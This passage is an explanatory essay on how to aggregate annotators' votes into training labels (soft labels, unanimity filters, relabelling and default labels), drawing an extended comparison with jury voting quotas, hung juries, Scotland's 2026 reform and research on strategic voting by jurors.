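Stricter filters leave fewer examples, so a comparison has to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. *RA-DPO* (2026) did this for a preference-training method, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, using texts that six annotators had judged for sexism. Models trained on pairs with more agreement fitted their training data better, but comparisons with random subsets showed that the better fit did not improve test scores.

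The same experiments offer a reason to drop exact ties. A model trained only on 665 pairs with a 3–3 vote finished with a training loss of 0.693, or ln 2, which is the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. It had learned essentially nothing about which answer to favour, which makes sense because the votes were evenly split. A unanimity filter would also discard 5–1 votes, which do contain information about the better answer.

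### What a unanimity filter removes

Take again the kind of joke that 60% of people find toxic, and suppose that a random panel of five judges each of many such jokes. If the model cannot tell these jokes apart, it will learn how often the remaining ones have the label "toxic":

| Treatment | Share of jokes kept | Probability of "toxic" that the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 100% | 60% |
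| Majority | 100% | 68% |
| Four of five | 42% | 79% |
| Unanimity | 9% | 88% |

The unanimity filter discards 91% of these jokes, but it would keep 77% of the jokes that 95% of people find toxic. The model therefore trains on many easy cases and very few contested ones, which it will still have to judge once people use it. The labels on the few contested jokes that remain overstate how common the larger group's view is. Majority rule also overstates this, and more so with larger panels.

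Disputed items also tend to be difficult for models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used models to remove easy examples from test sets. The stronger the model, the less annotators had agreed on the remaining examples. An agreement filter is likely to remove many of these examples.

If the developer filters the test set in the same way, nobody sees the loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a case from 2020. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators judged how the meanings of two sentences were related, and the models of the time were almost perfect on items with high agreement but no better than chance on items with low agreement. A test set of only unanimous items would have made those models look as if they had solved the task. *UrduMMLU* may have a milder version of this problem, since annotators probably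 disagree most on the hardest exam questions. However, some of the questions it dropped may have had bad answer options.

### Training on the vote shares

Soft labels keep every item and every vote. Suppose three of five annotators call a comment toxic, and let q be the probability of "toxic" that the model gives. During training, the model adjusts q to reduce a loss:

loss with a majority label = −ln q

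loss with a soft label = −0.6 · ln q − 0.4 · ln(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of annotators choose a label, and q is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model is trained only on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so the model learns to be certain. If it is trained on the vote shares instead, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns to reproduce the vote.

A developer can get the same effect with hard labels, as long as the losing votes are included in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) draws one of the votes at random each time the model goes through the training data. Over many passes, the comment is labeled "toxic" 60% of the time, and the average loss is the same as with a soft label. A developer can also treat the five votes as five separate training examples, which gives five times the soft-label loss. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced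 Classifier Evaluation* describes a 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate examples both did better than more complicated methods.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three tasks. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained model and repeated each run ten times. They measured accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities match the vote shares exactly and grows as the probabilities differ more from the shares.

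| Task | Annotators per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences are related | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| How polite a text is | 6.7 on average | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| What an ambiguous photo shows | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on the first task and made no significant difference on the other two. They reduced the divergence on all three. Singh and colleagues' results imply an average reduction of about 20%. They report it as 32%, which is the figure for the photos alone.

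Soft-label training directly minimises this divergence, so some reduction was to be expected. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* objects more generally that such measures show whether a model matches human opinion, not whether it makes good decisions. The models became more uncertain on items that divided people, but the correlation on the sentence task stayed weak, rising from 0.13 to 0.28. A developer who wants the model to abstain on disputed items would need a strong correlation.

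Soft labels may help partly because collecting more votes also corrects wrong labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by training on the original labels, the majority of the new votes, and the full vote shares. On a set of ambiguous images, switching from the majority labels to the full vote shares added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy. The benefit was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where people seldom disagree.

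Models trained on soft labels still do worse on contested items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a model trained on majority labels and one trained on soft labels both scored about 80% on posts where annotators agreed and 58% on posts where they disagreed. The gap was even larger for a third model, which predicted each annotator's vote separately.

Low scores on disputed items are partly unavoidable. For the jokes above, the label depends on who is on the panel, and a panel of five chooses "toxic" 68% of the time. Even a model with perfect information about the whole population's views could match the panel's label at most 68% of the time. Accuracy against a majority label is therefore a poor way to judge models on these items.

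One alternative is to ask people which output they find more reasonable. In *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, Xu, Theune and Braun (2024) showed 36 participants the probabilities from a model trained on vote shares and from one trained on majority labels. Participants generally preferred those from the vote-share model, but they saw only ten texts from each of two datasets.

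Many panels have only three or five members, which makes their vote shares imprecise. Dehghan and colleagues considered three annotators too few to learn from the full distribution of votes. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) reports a simulation in which accurate soft labels gave better estimates than hard labels, especially when data was scarce. With random errors added to the soft labels only, hard labels did better once there was enough data. Those errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the vote share of five annotators has a standard deviation of 0.22 if the true share is 60%.

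The simulation puts soft labels at a greater disadvantage than real annotation would, because its hard labels had no errors. In practice, a majority label comes from the same small panel as the vote shares, so it can be wrong too. Over many similar jokes, the vote shares average the true 60%, while the majority labels average 68%. A small panel is therefore a reason to collect more votes or more items, but a weak reason to discard the minority's votes.

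### When filtering helps

The argument for soft labels depends on the losing votes containing useful information. If those votes are mistakes, soft labels teach the model doubts that no careful person has. Suppose a comment is plainly toxic and each annotator clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The soft label will average 0.8, although the model should learn a probability close to 1.

A unanimity filter works well against such slips if the panel is small and the slips are frequent. If three annotators each err independently on 20% of items, majority labels are wrong 10.4% of the time and unanimous labels 1.5% of the time. The filter discards 48% of the items, which may be acceptable to a developer who has plenty of data. If five annotators each err independently on 5% of items, the filter makes little sense, because majority labels are already 99.9% correct and requiring unanimity would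 still discard 23% of the items.

The developer therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness, and can estimate this by giving a sample of split items to a second panel. If the first panel split only because annotators slip at random 5% of the time, a second panel of five will split on only 23% of those items, the same rate as on any others. If the items are like the jokes that divide people 60 to 40, the second panel will split on 91% of them. This test cannot separate differences of value from ambiguous wording, since both will divide the second panel too.

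Annotators can also report how sure they are. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three people compared pairs of answers and rated their confidence. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three felt certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Much of the disagreement was therefore on pairs that at least one person found hard to judge. But they were far from full agreement even when all three felt certain, and careless guessing is unlikely to explain those disagreements.

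The pattern of disagreements can also hint at their cause. Klie and colleagues suggest tabulating which labels annotators confuse with each other. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, 42.6% of the disagreements were between "hate" and "offensive", compared with 33.3% if they had been spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Random clicking would not favour that pair, but unclear definitions might, so the developer still has to read some of the disputed items.

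Pandya and colleagues examined 100 disputed posts from a dataset with five annotators per post. An expert judged 69% of the disagreements to be reasonable, such as whether a compliment about women's delicacy is sexist, and the rest to be noise. A unanimity filter would have removed all 100 posts, and soft labels would have kept the noise along with the reasonable dissent.

Klie and colleagues advise builders to inspect disputed items before filtering them, and to clarify the guidelines rather than filter where the guidelines failed to cover a case. They also mention keeping disputed items as a separate, harder test set. A developer who does this can train the model with and without a filter and compare the scores for unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 items separately. For the disputed items, a larger panel's vote shares are a better standard than the original majority label, which a single annotator's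 vote may have decided.

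## How have courts set the number of votes, and what happens when a jury hangs?

A criminal court needs a rule for how many jurors must agree on a verdict, and another for what happens to the defendant when too few agree. American judges and scholars have argued mainly about the number. Scotland changed its required number in 2026, and no American state treats a jury that falls short the way Scottish courts do.

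### The American rule

English law settled on unanimous verdicts in the 14th century, and every American state except Louisiana and Oregon kept them for serious crimes. According to Ballotpedia, Louisiana required all twelve jurors to agree until 1898, when it lowered the number to nine, and it raised the number to ten in 1973. Oregon began requiring ten votes in 1934.

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees defendants "an impartial jury" but does not specify how many jurors must agree on a verdict. In 1972, the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's and Louisiana's rules allowing convictions by non-unanimous juries. *Apodaca v. Oregon* dealt with the Sixth Amendment, and its companion case, *Johnson v. Louisiana*, with the right to due process.

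Povilonis (2026) describes in *Nonunanimous Acquittals* how Justice Lewis Powell's vote decided the case. Four justices believed the Sixth Amendment does not require unanimity. Powell believed it does, but only in federal trials. The four dissenters believed it requires unanimity in state trials too. Five of the nine therefore thought the amendment required unanimity, and eight thought it set the same rule for state and federal courts. Majority votes on those two questions would have struck down Oregon's rule, but the justices voted on the outcome, and Powell joined the four who upheld the rule.

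Neither case settled how low a quota could go. In *Burch v. Louisiana* (1979), the Court barred convictions by five of six jurors for all but petty offences, even though ten of twelve, the same share, remained lawful. The Court had ruled a year earlier that a jury needs at least six members, and in *Burch* it thought a split vote on a jury that small raised similar concerns.

A statistical argument supports the distinction. If jurors err independently, are each right 80% of the time, and half of all defendants are guilty, a 5–1 vote for conviction makes guilt 256 times as likely as innocence. A 10–2 vote makes it about 65,500 times as likely. Likewise, agreement among eight of ten annotators is much stronger evidence for a label than agreement among four of five, so a percentage quota is hard to interpret without the panel size.

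In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Sixth Amendment requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious offence, in state courts as well as federal ones (SCOTUSblog, *Ramos v. Louisiana*). A Louisiana jury had found Evangelisto Ramos guilty of murder by ten votes to two, and he was serving life without parole.

Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, relied on English common law, the practice of the early states and the legal treatises of the time, which all treated unanimity as part of a jury trial. He refused to weigh that right against research on how juries perform. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says unanimous jury verdicts are required for serious crimes* (2020) quotes his statement that the Court's task was to protect liberty, "not balance it away aided by no more than social statistics". The history is less clear than his account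 suggests, because James Madison's draft of the amendment expressly required unanimity for conviction and Congress deleted the clause. Legislators may have rejected the requirement or thought that the word "jury" already implied it.

Gorsuch also described the origins of the two exceptions. Louisiana adopted its rule at a convention that set out to establish "the supremacy of the white race". The state could no longer openly exclude Black citizens from juries, so the delegates chose a quota that white jurors could usually reach without them. Oregon changed its constitution after a trial in which a single holdout juror kept the jury from convicting a Jewish defendant of murder. Gorsuch linked that change to the rise of the Ku Klux Klan.

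In dissent, Samuel Alito replied that a rule's origins do not show whether it is sound and that both states had relied on *Apodaca* for more than 40 years. His point about origins does not answer the historical argument, which would also apply to a state that had adopted the same quota for good reasons.

In *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), the Court held that *Ramos* does not apply retroactively when federal courts review final convictions, though state courts could still apply it that way. Oregon's supreme court reopened old convictions in 2022. Louisiana's refused by five votes to two, denying new trials to as many as 1,500 prisoners, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Louisiana court refuses to budge on non-unanimous verdicts*.

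### Scotland's ten votes of fifteen

A Scottish criminal jury has 15 members. Until the end of 2025, eight votes were enough to convict, and jurors who wanted to acquit could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", which had the same legal effect. The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished "not proven" and raised the threshold for conviction to at least two-thirds of the jurors, or ten of the full 15, from 1 January 2026.

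The two changes are connected. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary, Angela Constance, called the old verdict widely misunderstood and said it could leave the accused with a lingering stigma. But the Scottish Government's *Not proven jury reforms* cites evidence that jurors may convict more often when they have only two verdicts. The higher quota is meant to keep those convictions safe. An annotation project that removes its "unsure" button could face a similar problem, because annotators who would have pressed it now have to vote for a label.

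If fewer than ten jurors vote "guilty", the result is an acquittal, even if nine want to convict and six do not. *Trial by jury in Scotland* explains that a Scottish criminal jury therefore cannot hang. The old quota also defaulted to acquittal. According to the Scottish Government, this applied even to an equal split, which could happen if a juror fell ill.

The table compares these rules with some others. Courts in England and Wales accept ten votes out of twelve only after the jury has spent at least two hours trying to reach a unanimous verdict.

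| Court | Votes needed to convict | Votes needed to acquit | If neither verdict has enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 American states | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Hung jury, possible retrial |
| Oregon, since *Ramos* | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | Hung jury, possible retrial |
| England and Wales | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | Hung jury, possible retrial |
| Scotland, until 2025 | 8 of 15 | No separate quota | Cannot happen: the default is acquittal |
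| Scotland, since 2026 | 10 of 15 | No separate quota | Cannot happen: the default is acquittal |

The Law Society of Scotland, the professional body for solicitors, opposed the reform. Its *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) argues that the "not proven" verdict protected people against miscarriages of justice, and that the new quota is still well below the unanimity or near unanimity required in similar jurisdictions such as England and Wales. When the bill passed by 71 votes to 46, the Law Society's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) called the changes untested. In June 2026, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) noted that nobody had yet fully assessed their effects.

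The comparison with England is fair for a single trial, but it leaves out what happens when a jury falls short of the required votes. Suppose each juror independently has a 60% chance of voting "guilty". A Scottish jury would convict 40% of the time and otherwise acquit for good. An English jury would convict 8% of the time, almost never acquit, and hang in 91% of trials. One retrial would raise the chance of an English conviction to 16%. Up to six trials would raise it to 40%, the same as in Scotland, and retrying the case until a jury agreed would raise it to 97%.

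Real jurors talk to one another, so they deadlock far less often than this. In England and Wales, typically fewer than 1% of juries fail to return a verdict, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*. The Law Society's concern is therefore valid in practice, but only because English prosecutors can rarely retry a case repeatedly.

### How often American juries hang

Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues collected figures from 30 large urban jurisdictions for 1996 to 1998 in *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (2002). On average, 6.2% of felony jury trials ended with a hung jury. The rate was highest in Los Angeles County, at 14.8%, and lowest in Pierce County, Washington, at 0.1%.

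Some of that range arises because courts count hung juries differently. Some record a hung jury if the jurors deadlock on any charge, others only if they deadlock on the most serious charge or on every charge. Federal courts report more uniformly. Their criminal juries also had to be unanimous but hung in only 2.1% to 3.0% of trials between 1980 and 1997, so the number of votes required is clearly not the only thing that affects how often juries hang.

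*Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) estimates the effect of a lower quota from how hung juries had split. In 58% of them, at least three jurors were holding out when deliberation ended, so those juries would also have hung under a five-sixths quota (ten of twelve). The other 42% would have reached a verdict, which would lower the hung-jury rate from 6.2% to 3.6%.

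This calculation assumes that jurors behave the same way under either quota, and Louisiana's experience casts doubt on that. The National Criminal Justice Association's *In Louisiana, move to unanimous verdicts hasn't resulted in more mistrials* summarises a newspaper's count of trials before and after the state began to require unanimity. Under the ten-vote quota, 4.6% of nearly 2,000 juries hung. Under unanimity, 24 of 542 did, or 4.4%. Diamond and colleagues' calculation, run in reverse, would have predicted about 43 hung juries under unanimity.

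Lawyers told the newspaper that jury selection had become more cautious, deliberations longer and plea discussions sometimes fuller. Juries may also have compromised more often by convicting on a lesser charge. Both the cases that reached a jury and the jurors' behaviour may therefore have changed, and the count does not distinguish between these changes.

### What follows a hung jury

American law treats a hung jury almost as if the trial had never taken place. The constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence does not apply, and there is no fixed limit on retrials. Nine of the counties in Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' survey could report what became of their 453 hung juries:

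| Next step | Share of hung juries |
|---|---|
| Trial by a new jury | 32.0% |
| Guilty plea | 31.8% |
| Dismissal of the charges | 21.6% |
| Trial by a judge alone | 2.4% |
| Other | 12.1% |

The new juries convicted in 69% of their trials, acquitted in 19% and hung again in 8%; the remaining 4% were mistrials for other reasons. Overall, about 55% of the cases ended in a conviction or guilty plea, and about 29% in an acquittal or dismissal. A hung jury is therefore much worse for a defendant than an acquittal, even though neither establishes guilt.

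The second juries' results look much like those of first juries in the wider survey, which convicted in 71% of trials, acquitted in 19% and hung in 6%. If the cases themselves had caused the deadlocks, the second juries should have hung far more often. This suggests that many deadlocks depended on who happened to be on the first jury. But the evidence is thin, because there were only about 145 retrials, and prosecutors had probably dropped many of the weakest cases and could improve the rest before the retrial. A developer can run the same test by sending split items to a second panel.

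### Should an acquittal need every vote?

In 49 states, a jury that votes 11–1 to acquit is hung, and the prosecutor may retry the case. Povilonis thinks this rule is a mistake. *Ramos* requires unanimity only for convictions. In 2021, Oregon's supreme court therefore kept the state's rule that ten votes are enough to acquit, and the US Supreme Court has since declined to hear a case that asked it to require unanimity for acquittals.

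Povilonis argues mainly from the burden of proof. A conviction means the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a juror who still has doubts is a reason to question whether it has. An acquittal means only that the prosecution has failed to prove guilt. If ten jurors have reasonable doubts, the two who don't give little reason to think the prosecution might have succeeded. Yet when either verdict must be unanimous, a prosecutor can prevent an acquittal by persuading a single juror.

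Povilonis adds that a retrial favours the prosecution, which has now seen the defence's case. The defendant may have to pay for another defence, wait in jail or plead guilty to end the ordeal. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same murders. Two juries hung and four convicted him, but higher courts overturned all four convictions. Flowers spent about two decades in prison.

Three imaginary trials illustrate the argument. Suppose, purely for illustration, that "beyond reasonable doubt" means more than 95% certainty:

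| Trial | How sure the jurors are of guilt | Result in 49 states | Result in Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten are 93% sure, two are 96% sure | Hung jury | Acquittal |
| B | All twelve are 93% sure | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| C | Ten are 5% sure, two are 96% sure | Hung jury | Acquittal |

The defendant in trial C is much more likely to be innocent than the one in trial B, but under unanimity only the defendant in trial B goes free. Oregon's rule fixes this by freeing the defendant in trial C as well. It also frees the defendant in trial A, who every juror thinks is very probably guilty. Povilonis replies to this objection that trial B has almost the same evidence and ends in acquittal everywhere.

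The reply is persuasive as far as it goes, but trials A and C both produce a 10–2 vote, so they have the same outcome under any quota. How much Oregon's rule helps innocent people depends on which kind of trial is more common, and nobody knows. If jurors vote independently and half of all defendants are guilty, a 10–2 vote to acquit makes innocence about 26 times as likely as guilt, even if each juror is right only 60% of the time. But jurors who have heard the same evidence and argued about it are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

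The change would also affect few trials. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that 24% of hung juries leaned towards acquittal and 42% had no more than two holdouts. If juries leaning either way had equally many holdouts, about 10% of hung juries would become acquittals under Oregon's rule, or 0.6% of all jury trials at the 6.2% hung-jury rate. Later experiments with mock juries suggest even fewer, since holdouts for conviction gave way more easily than holdouts for acquittal. Povilonis also says that prosecutors keep pursuing almost 80% of cases after a hung jury, but that figure includes every case that wasn't dismissed, and only about a third of the cases in the survey went to a second trial.

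Povilonis is less convincing on racial bias. An Oregon judge worried that ten white jurors could acquit a white police officer of killing an unarmed Black person over the votes of two Black jurors. Povilonis answers that a lone white juror who blocks eleven Black jurors from acquitting a Black defendant is worse and more likely, because it takes only one person. But juries with eleven Black members are rare in most of the country and juries with two are common, so the judge's example may well be more realistic.

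The argument also doesn't settle whether the number should be ten. If an acquittal means only that the prosecution has failed to convince the jury, an 11–1 vote to convict should arguably be an acquittal too. Povilonis concedes that this view may have merit but rejects it because one stubborn juror could then free a guilty defendant. Scotland does acquit when too few jurors vote to convict, but its quota is lower, so it takes six jurors to block a conviction. Povilonis makes a strong case for treating the two verdicts differently, but it supports ten votes only as a compromise.

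### What a missed quota means for labels

A quota needs a second rule for what happens when the votes fall short. In death penalty cases, the same votes under the same quota can lead to opposite sentences, depending on that rule. Most American states with the death penalty require a unanimous jury to impose it. If the jury votes 11–1 for death, California puts the question to a new jury, and most other states impose a life sentence. In Missouri, the judge can still choose death, and The Marshall Project's *Non-unanimous jury verdicts* lists it as one of only two states where this is possible.

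Annotation projects have similar options. Take again the jokes that 60% of people find toxic, with random panels of five and a quota of four votes for either label. The panel deadlocks on 58% of these jokes, and the developer's next step largely determines what the model learns:

| In court | In annotation | Jokes with a label | Share of those labelled "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrials until a jury agrees | Relabelling by new panels until one reaches the quota | 100% | 79% |
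| Dismissal | Discarding the item | 42% | 79% |
| Trial by a judge | A single expert decides | 100% | 68% |
| Acquittal by default | Default label "not toxic" | 100% | 34% |
| No equivalent | Default label "toxic" | 100% | 91% |
| Leaving the jury hung | Training the model to abstain on the item | 42% | 79% |

The expert in this example is as likely as anyone else to find a joke toxic. The result is then the same as a simple majority vote of the original panel, so the higher quota only adds work. An expert improves the labels only if they know something the panel did not. The table leaves out guilty pleas because annotation has no defendant who can bargain.

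Relabelling works well against careless mistakes. If annotators err independently on 20% of items, new panels under the four-vote quota eventually label every item, using an average of 6.7 votes per item and getting 0.9% of the labels wrong. A single majority vote of seven annotators would be wrong 3.3% of the time. Relabelling is a poor way to settle differences of value, because it repeats the vote until one side wins by a wide margin, and the larger group usually does. With a unanimity rule, the jokes would need about 11 panels each, 88% would end up labelled "toxic", and anyone who saw only the final 5–0 votes would think that people agreed.

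Unlike a court, a developer can keep the first panel's votes. If two panels have voted 3–2 and 2–3, their combined 5–5 split is useful information about the item, and the developer should keep it even if a third panel votes unanimously.

**A default label** settles every item, but the default side no longer has to meet a quota of its own. If "harmless" is the default and "harmful" needs four votes of five, two votes for "harmless" are enough. The single-flag rule is the reverse, with "harmful" as the default. The developer should choose the default by asking which mistake would do more damage, which is also the reasoning behind the presumption of innocence in criminal law.

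The two labels can also have different quotas, with a gap in which neither is met, as in Oregon. A safety project with five votes per item might accept "harmless" only if all five agree, accept "harmful" with at least two votes, and send items with exactly one "harmful" vote to a second panel. A single flag, whether a stray click or a sincere objection, would then lead to a review without deciding the label.

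**Abstention** has a less exact counterpart. Lorimer, in *Hung jury*, describes the hung jury as a de facto third verdict and Scotland's "not proven" as a more sophisticated "too close to call" option. In the Scottish Government's jury research, 24 of 64 mock juries returned "not proven". But that verdict freed the defendant just as "not guilty" did. Similarly, if a dataset labels disputed items "harmless" and adds a note about the dispute, the note is useful to anyone who reads the dataset, but the model will learn to answer "harmless" unless the developer also uses the note in training.

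Relabelling and expert review can also fail to settle an item, so the procedure needs a final step. In New Zealand, a second hung jury normally ends the prosecution unless there are compelling reasons for a third trial. A developer could likewise allow one new panel and decide in advance whether, if that panel also deadlocks, to give the item a default label, remove it from the dataset or use it as an example on which the model should abstain.

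## Do people vote differently when the required number of votes changes?

People who know the quota may vote differently because of it, but the calculations so far have mostly assumed that votes stay the same when the quota changes. Economists have worked out when people should change their votes, and researchers have looked for the effect in laboratories and court records.

### Why a juror might vote against the evidence

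The best-known argument comes from *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 article by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) explains it for general readers. In their model, a jury convicts if every juror votes "guilty" and otherwise acquits. All the jurors want the correct verdict. Each has a piece of evidence the others haven't seen, and they vote without discussing the case.

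Suppose there are three jurors, each juror's evidence is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and both errors are equally bad. One juror has evidence of innocence, which on its own makes guilt 30% likely. That juror can reason as follows:

1. If either of the others votes "not guilty", the defendant goes free whatever I do.
2. My vote therefore matters only if both of the others vote "guilty".
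3. If they vote honestly, both have evidence of guilt. Two pieces of evidence for guilt and one against make guilt 70% likely.
4. In the only case where my vote matters, the defendant is probably guilty, so I should vote "guilty".

If every juror follows this reasoning and votes "guilty" regardless of their evidence, the votes reveal nothing, and a juror with evidence of innocence should trust that evidence after all. The jurors are in equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing strategy alone, when those with evidence of innocence vote "guilty" some of the time.

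Let x be the probability that they do, and assume that jurors with evidence of guilt always vote "guilty". Each juror then votes "guilty" with probability 0.7 + 0.3x if the defendant is guilty and 0.3 + 0.7x if the defendant is innocent. In equilibrium, a juror with evidence of innocence must find guilt and innocence equally likely when the other n − 1 jurors have all voted "guilty":

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3x)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7x)ⁿ⁻¹

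Solving for x gives these results, with honest voting and simple majority rule for comparison:

| | 3 jurors | 6 jurors | 12 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors with evidence of innocence who vote "guilty" (x) | 31% | 65% | 82% |
| Innocent defendants convicted, unanimity, strategic votes | 14% | 19% | 21% |
| Innocent defendants convicted, unanimity, honest votes | 2.7% | 0.07% | almost 0% |
| Innocent defendants convicted, majority rule | 22% | 7% | 4% |
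| Guilty defendants acquitted, unanimity, strategic votes | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted, unanimity, honest votes | 66% | 88% | 99% |

If jurors vote strategically, a larger jury that must be unanimous convicts more innocent people. Majority rule avoids this problem because a juror's vote matters only when the others are about evenly split, and then the juror's own evidence is a good guide. A three-person jury, though, convicts fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, so the article's title applies only to larger juries.

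Strategic voting also prevents some wrong verdicts. If jurors voted honestly under unanimity, a large jury would acquit nearly every guilty defendant. Strategic voting partly corrects for this, and with six jurors it reduces the overall share of wrong verdicts from 44% to 34%.

The same logic applies to any quota. If voters share the same aim, honest voting is in everyone's interest when the quota is the one the earlier formula recommends. If the quota is too high, a voter whose vote decides the outcome can infer that enough others have already seen harm, and should vote "harmful" even without having seen it. If the quota is too low, that voter should not vote "harmful", even after seeing harm.

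Under the single-flag rule with five annotators who are each right 80% of the time, an annotator who thinks a comment is toxic decides the label only if the other four think it is harmless. If toxic and harmless comments are equally common, the odds are then 64 to 1 that the comment is harmless. An annotator who knew the rule, cared only about accuracy and trusted the others would therefore not flag it. Flagging honestly makes sense only if a missed harm is more than 64 times as bad as a false alarm, which is also the point at which the single-flag rule becomes the best quota.

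### Testing the argument with volunteers

Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the theory is "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason". In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested how people do vote. Volunteers voted in juries of three or six, under majority rule or unanimity, with or without a straw poll first. Each volunteer's private evidence was right 70% of the time, so the predictions above apply directly.

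Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, summarise what happened under unanimity without a straw poll:

| | 3 jurors, predicted | 3 jurors, observed | 6 jurors, predicted | 6 jurors, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" votes despite evidence of innocence | 31% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| Innocent defendants convicted | 14% | 19% | 19% | 3% |

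Many people did vote against their own evidence, and more did so in the larger jury. But the juries of six rarely convicted an innocent defendant and, contrary to the prediction, convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a conviction needs all six votes. If 65% of jurors with evidence of innocence vote "guilty", each juror has a 76% chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant, and all six do so 19% of the time. If only 48% do, each juror's chance is 64%, and all six vote to convict less than 7% of the time. Unanimity therefore keeps much of its protection for innocent defendants if jurors are even somewhat less strategic than the theory predicts. Guarnaschelli and colleagues accounted for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option.

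Anderson and colleagues used juries of 12 and found much less strategic voting. Each volunteer saw one marble from a hidden cup and voted on which of two cups it came from. The marble matched the cup 75% of the time. A correct verdict paid each juror $4, a wrongful acquittal $2 and a wrongful conviction nothing, although the instructions never mentioned guilt or juries. When everyone voted at once, 19% of those with evidence of innocence voted "guilty" under unanimity, compared with a predicted 72%. When ten votes were required, 15% did, compared with a predicted 39%. The difference between the two rules was not statistically significant.

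Because the volunteers voted honestly, they almost never convicted. Anderson and colleagues recorded no convictions in 60 rounds under unanimity, although the defendant was guilty in 21. Under the ten-vote quota, the volunteers convicted in two of the 32 rounds with a guilty defendant.

Letting volunteers hear earlier votes had a much larger effect than changing the quota. When they voted one after another in other sessions, the share who voted "guilty" despite evidence of innocence rose to 56% under unanimity and 35% under the ten-vote quota. In one round, all 12 voted to convict an innocent defendant, although eight of them had evidence of innocence. Such errors were uncommon, and voting in turn also produced more correct convictions. Under the ten-vote quota, it raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 75%.

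That improvement is a weak argument for showing annotators one another's votes. If 12 people with this evidence voted honestly and alone, a quota of seven would give the right answer about 97% of the time. The volunteers were not that consistent, but much of their gain from seeing other votes came from offsetting a quota that was too high, and a developer can lower the quota instead.

### When the jury can hang or talk

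In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the jury acquits whenever it falls short of unanimity, whereas most American juries would hang. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds the possibility of a hung jury and finds that, under fairly general conditions, jurors then do best to vote honestly.

The example with three jurors shows why. Suppose a hung jury leads to a new trial, that this continues until some jury agrees, and that the other jurors vote honestly. The final verdict is then wrong about 7% of the time. A juror with evidence of innocence can now affect the outcome in two situations:

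- If both of the others vote "guilty", a "guilty" vote convicts a defendant who has a 30% chance of being innocent. A "not guilty" vote leads to a retrial, where the chance of error is only 7%.
- If both of the others vote "not guilty", a "not guilty" vote completes an acquittal that has a 7% chance of being wrong. A "guilty" vote forces a retrial that is no more accurate.

An honest vote is at least as accurate as a dishonest one in both situations. It also makes a retrial less likely overall, because the other two jurors are more likely to agree with this juror (37%) than to agree on the opposite verdict (21%). So voting honestly is the juror's best strategy in this example, however much the juror wants to avoid a retrial.

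Which model fits annotation better depends on what happens to items that miss the quota. If a developer requires unanimity for "harmless" and labels everything else "harmful", an annotator who knows this has the incentives in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. If the developer requires unanimity for both labels and sends split items to new panels, the incentives are closer to those in Coughlan's model.

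Coughlan also considered a jury that holds a non-binding straw poll. If all the jurors would want the same verdict once they knew all the evidence, they have no reason to lie in the poll, and the quota no longer causes strategic voting. In Guarnaschelli and colleagues' experiment, about 90% of volunteers reported their evidence truthfully in the straw poll, and when the poll wasn't tied, 83% of final votes followed it.

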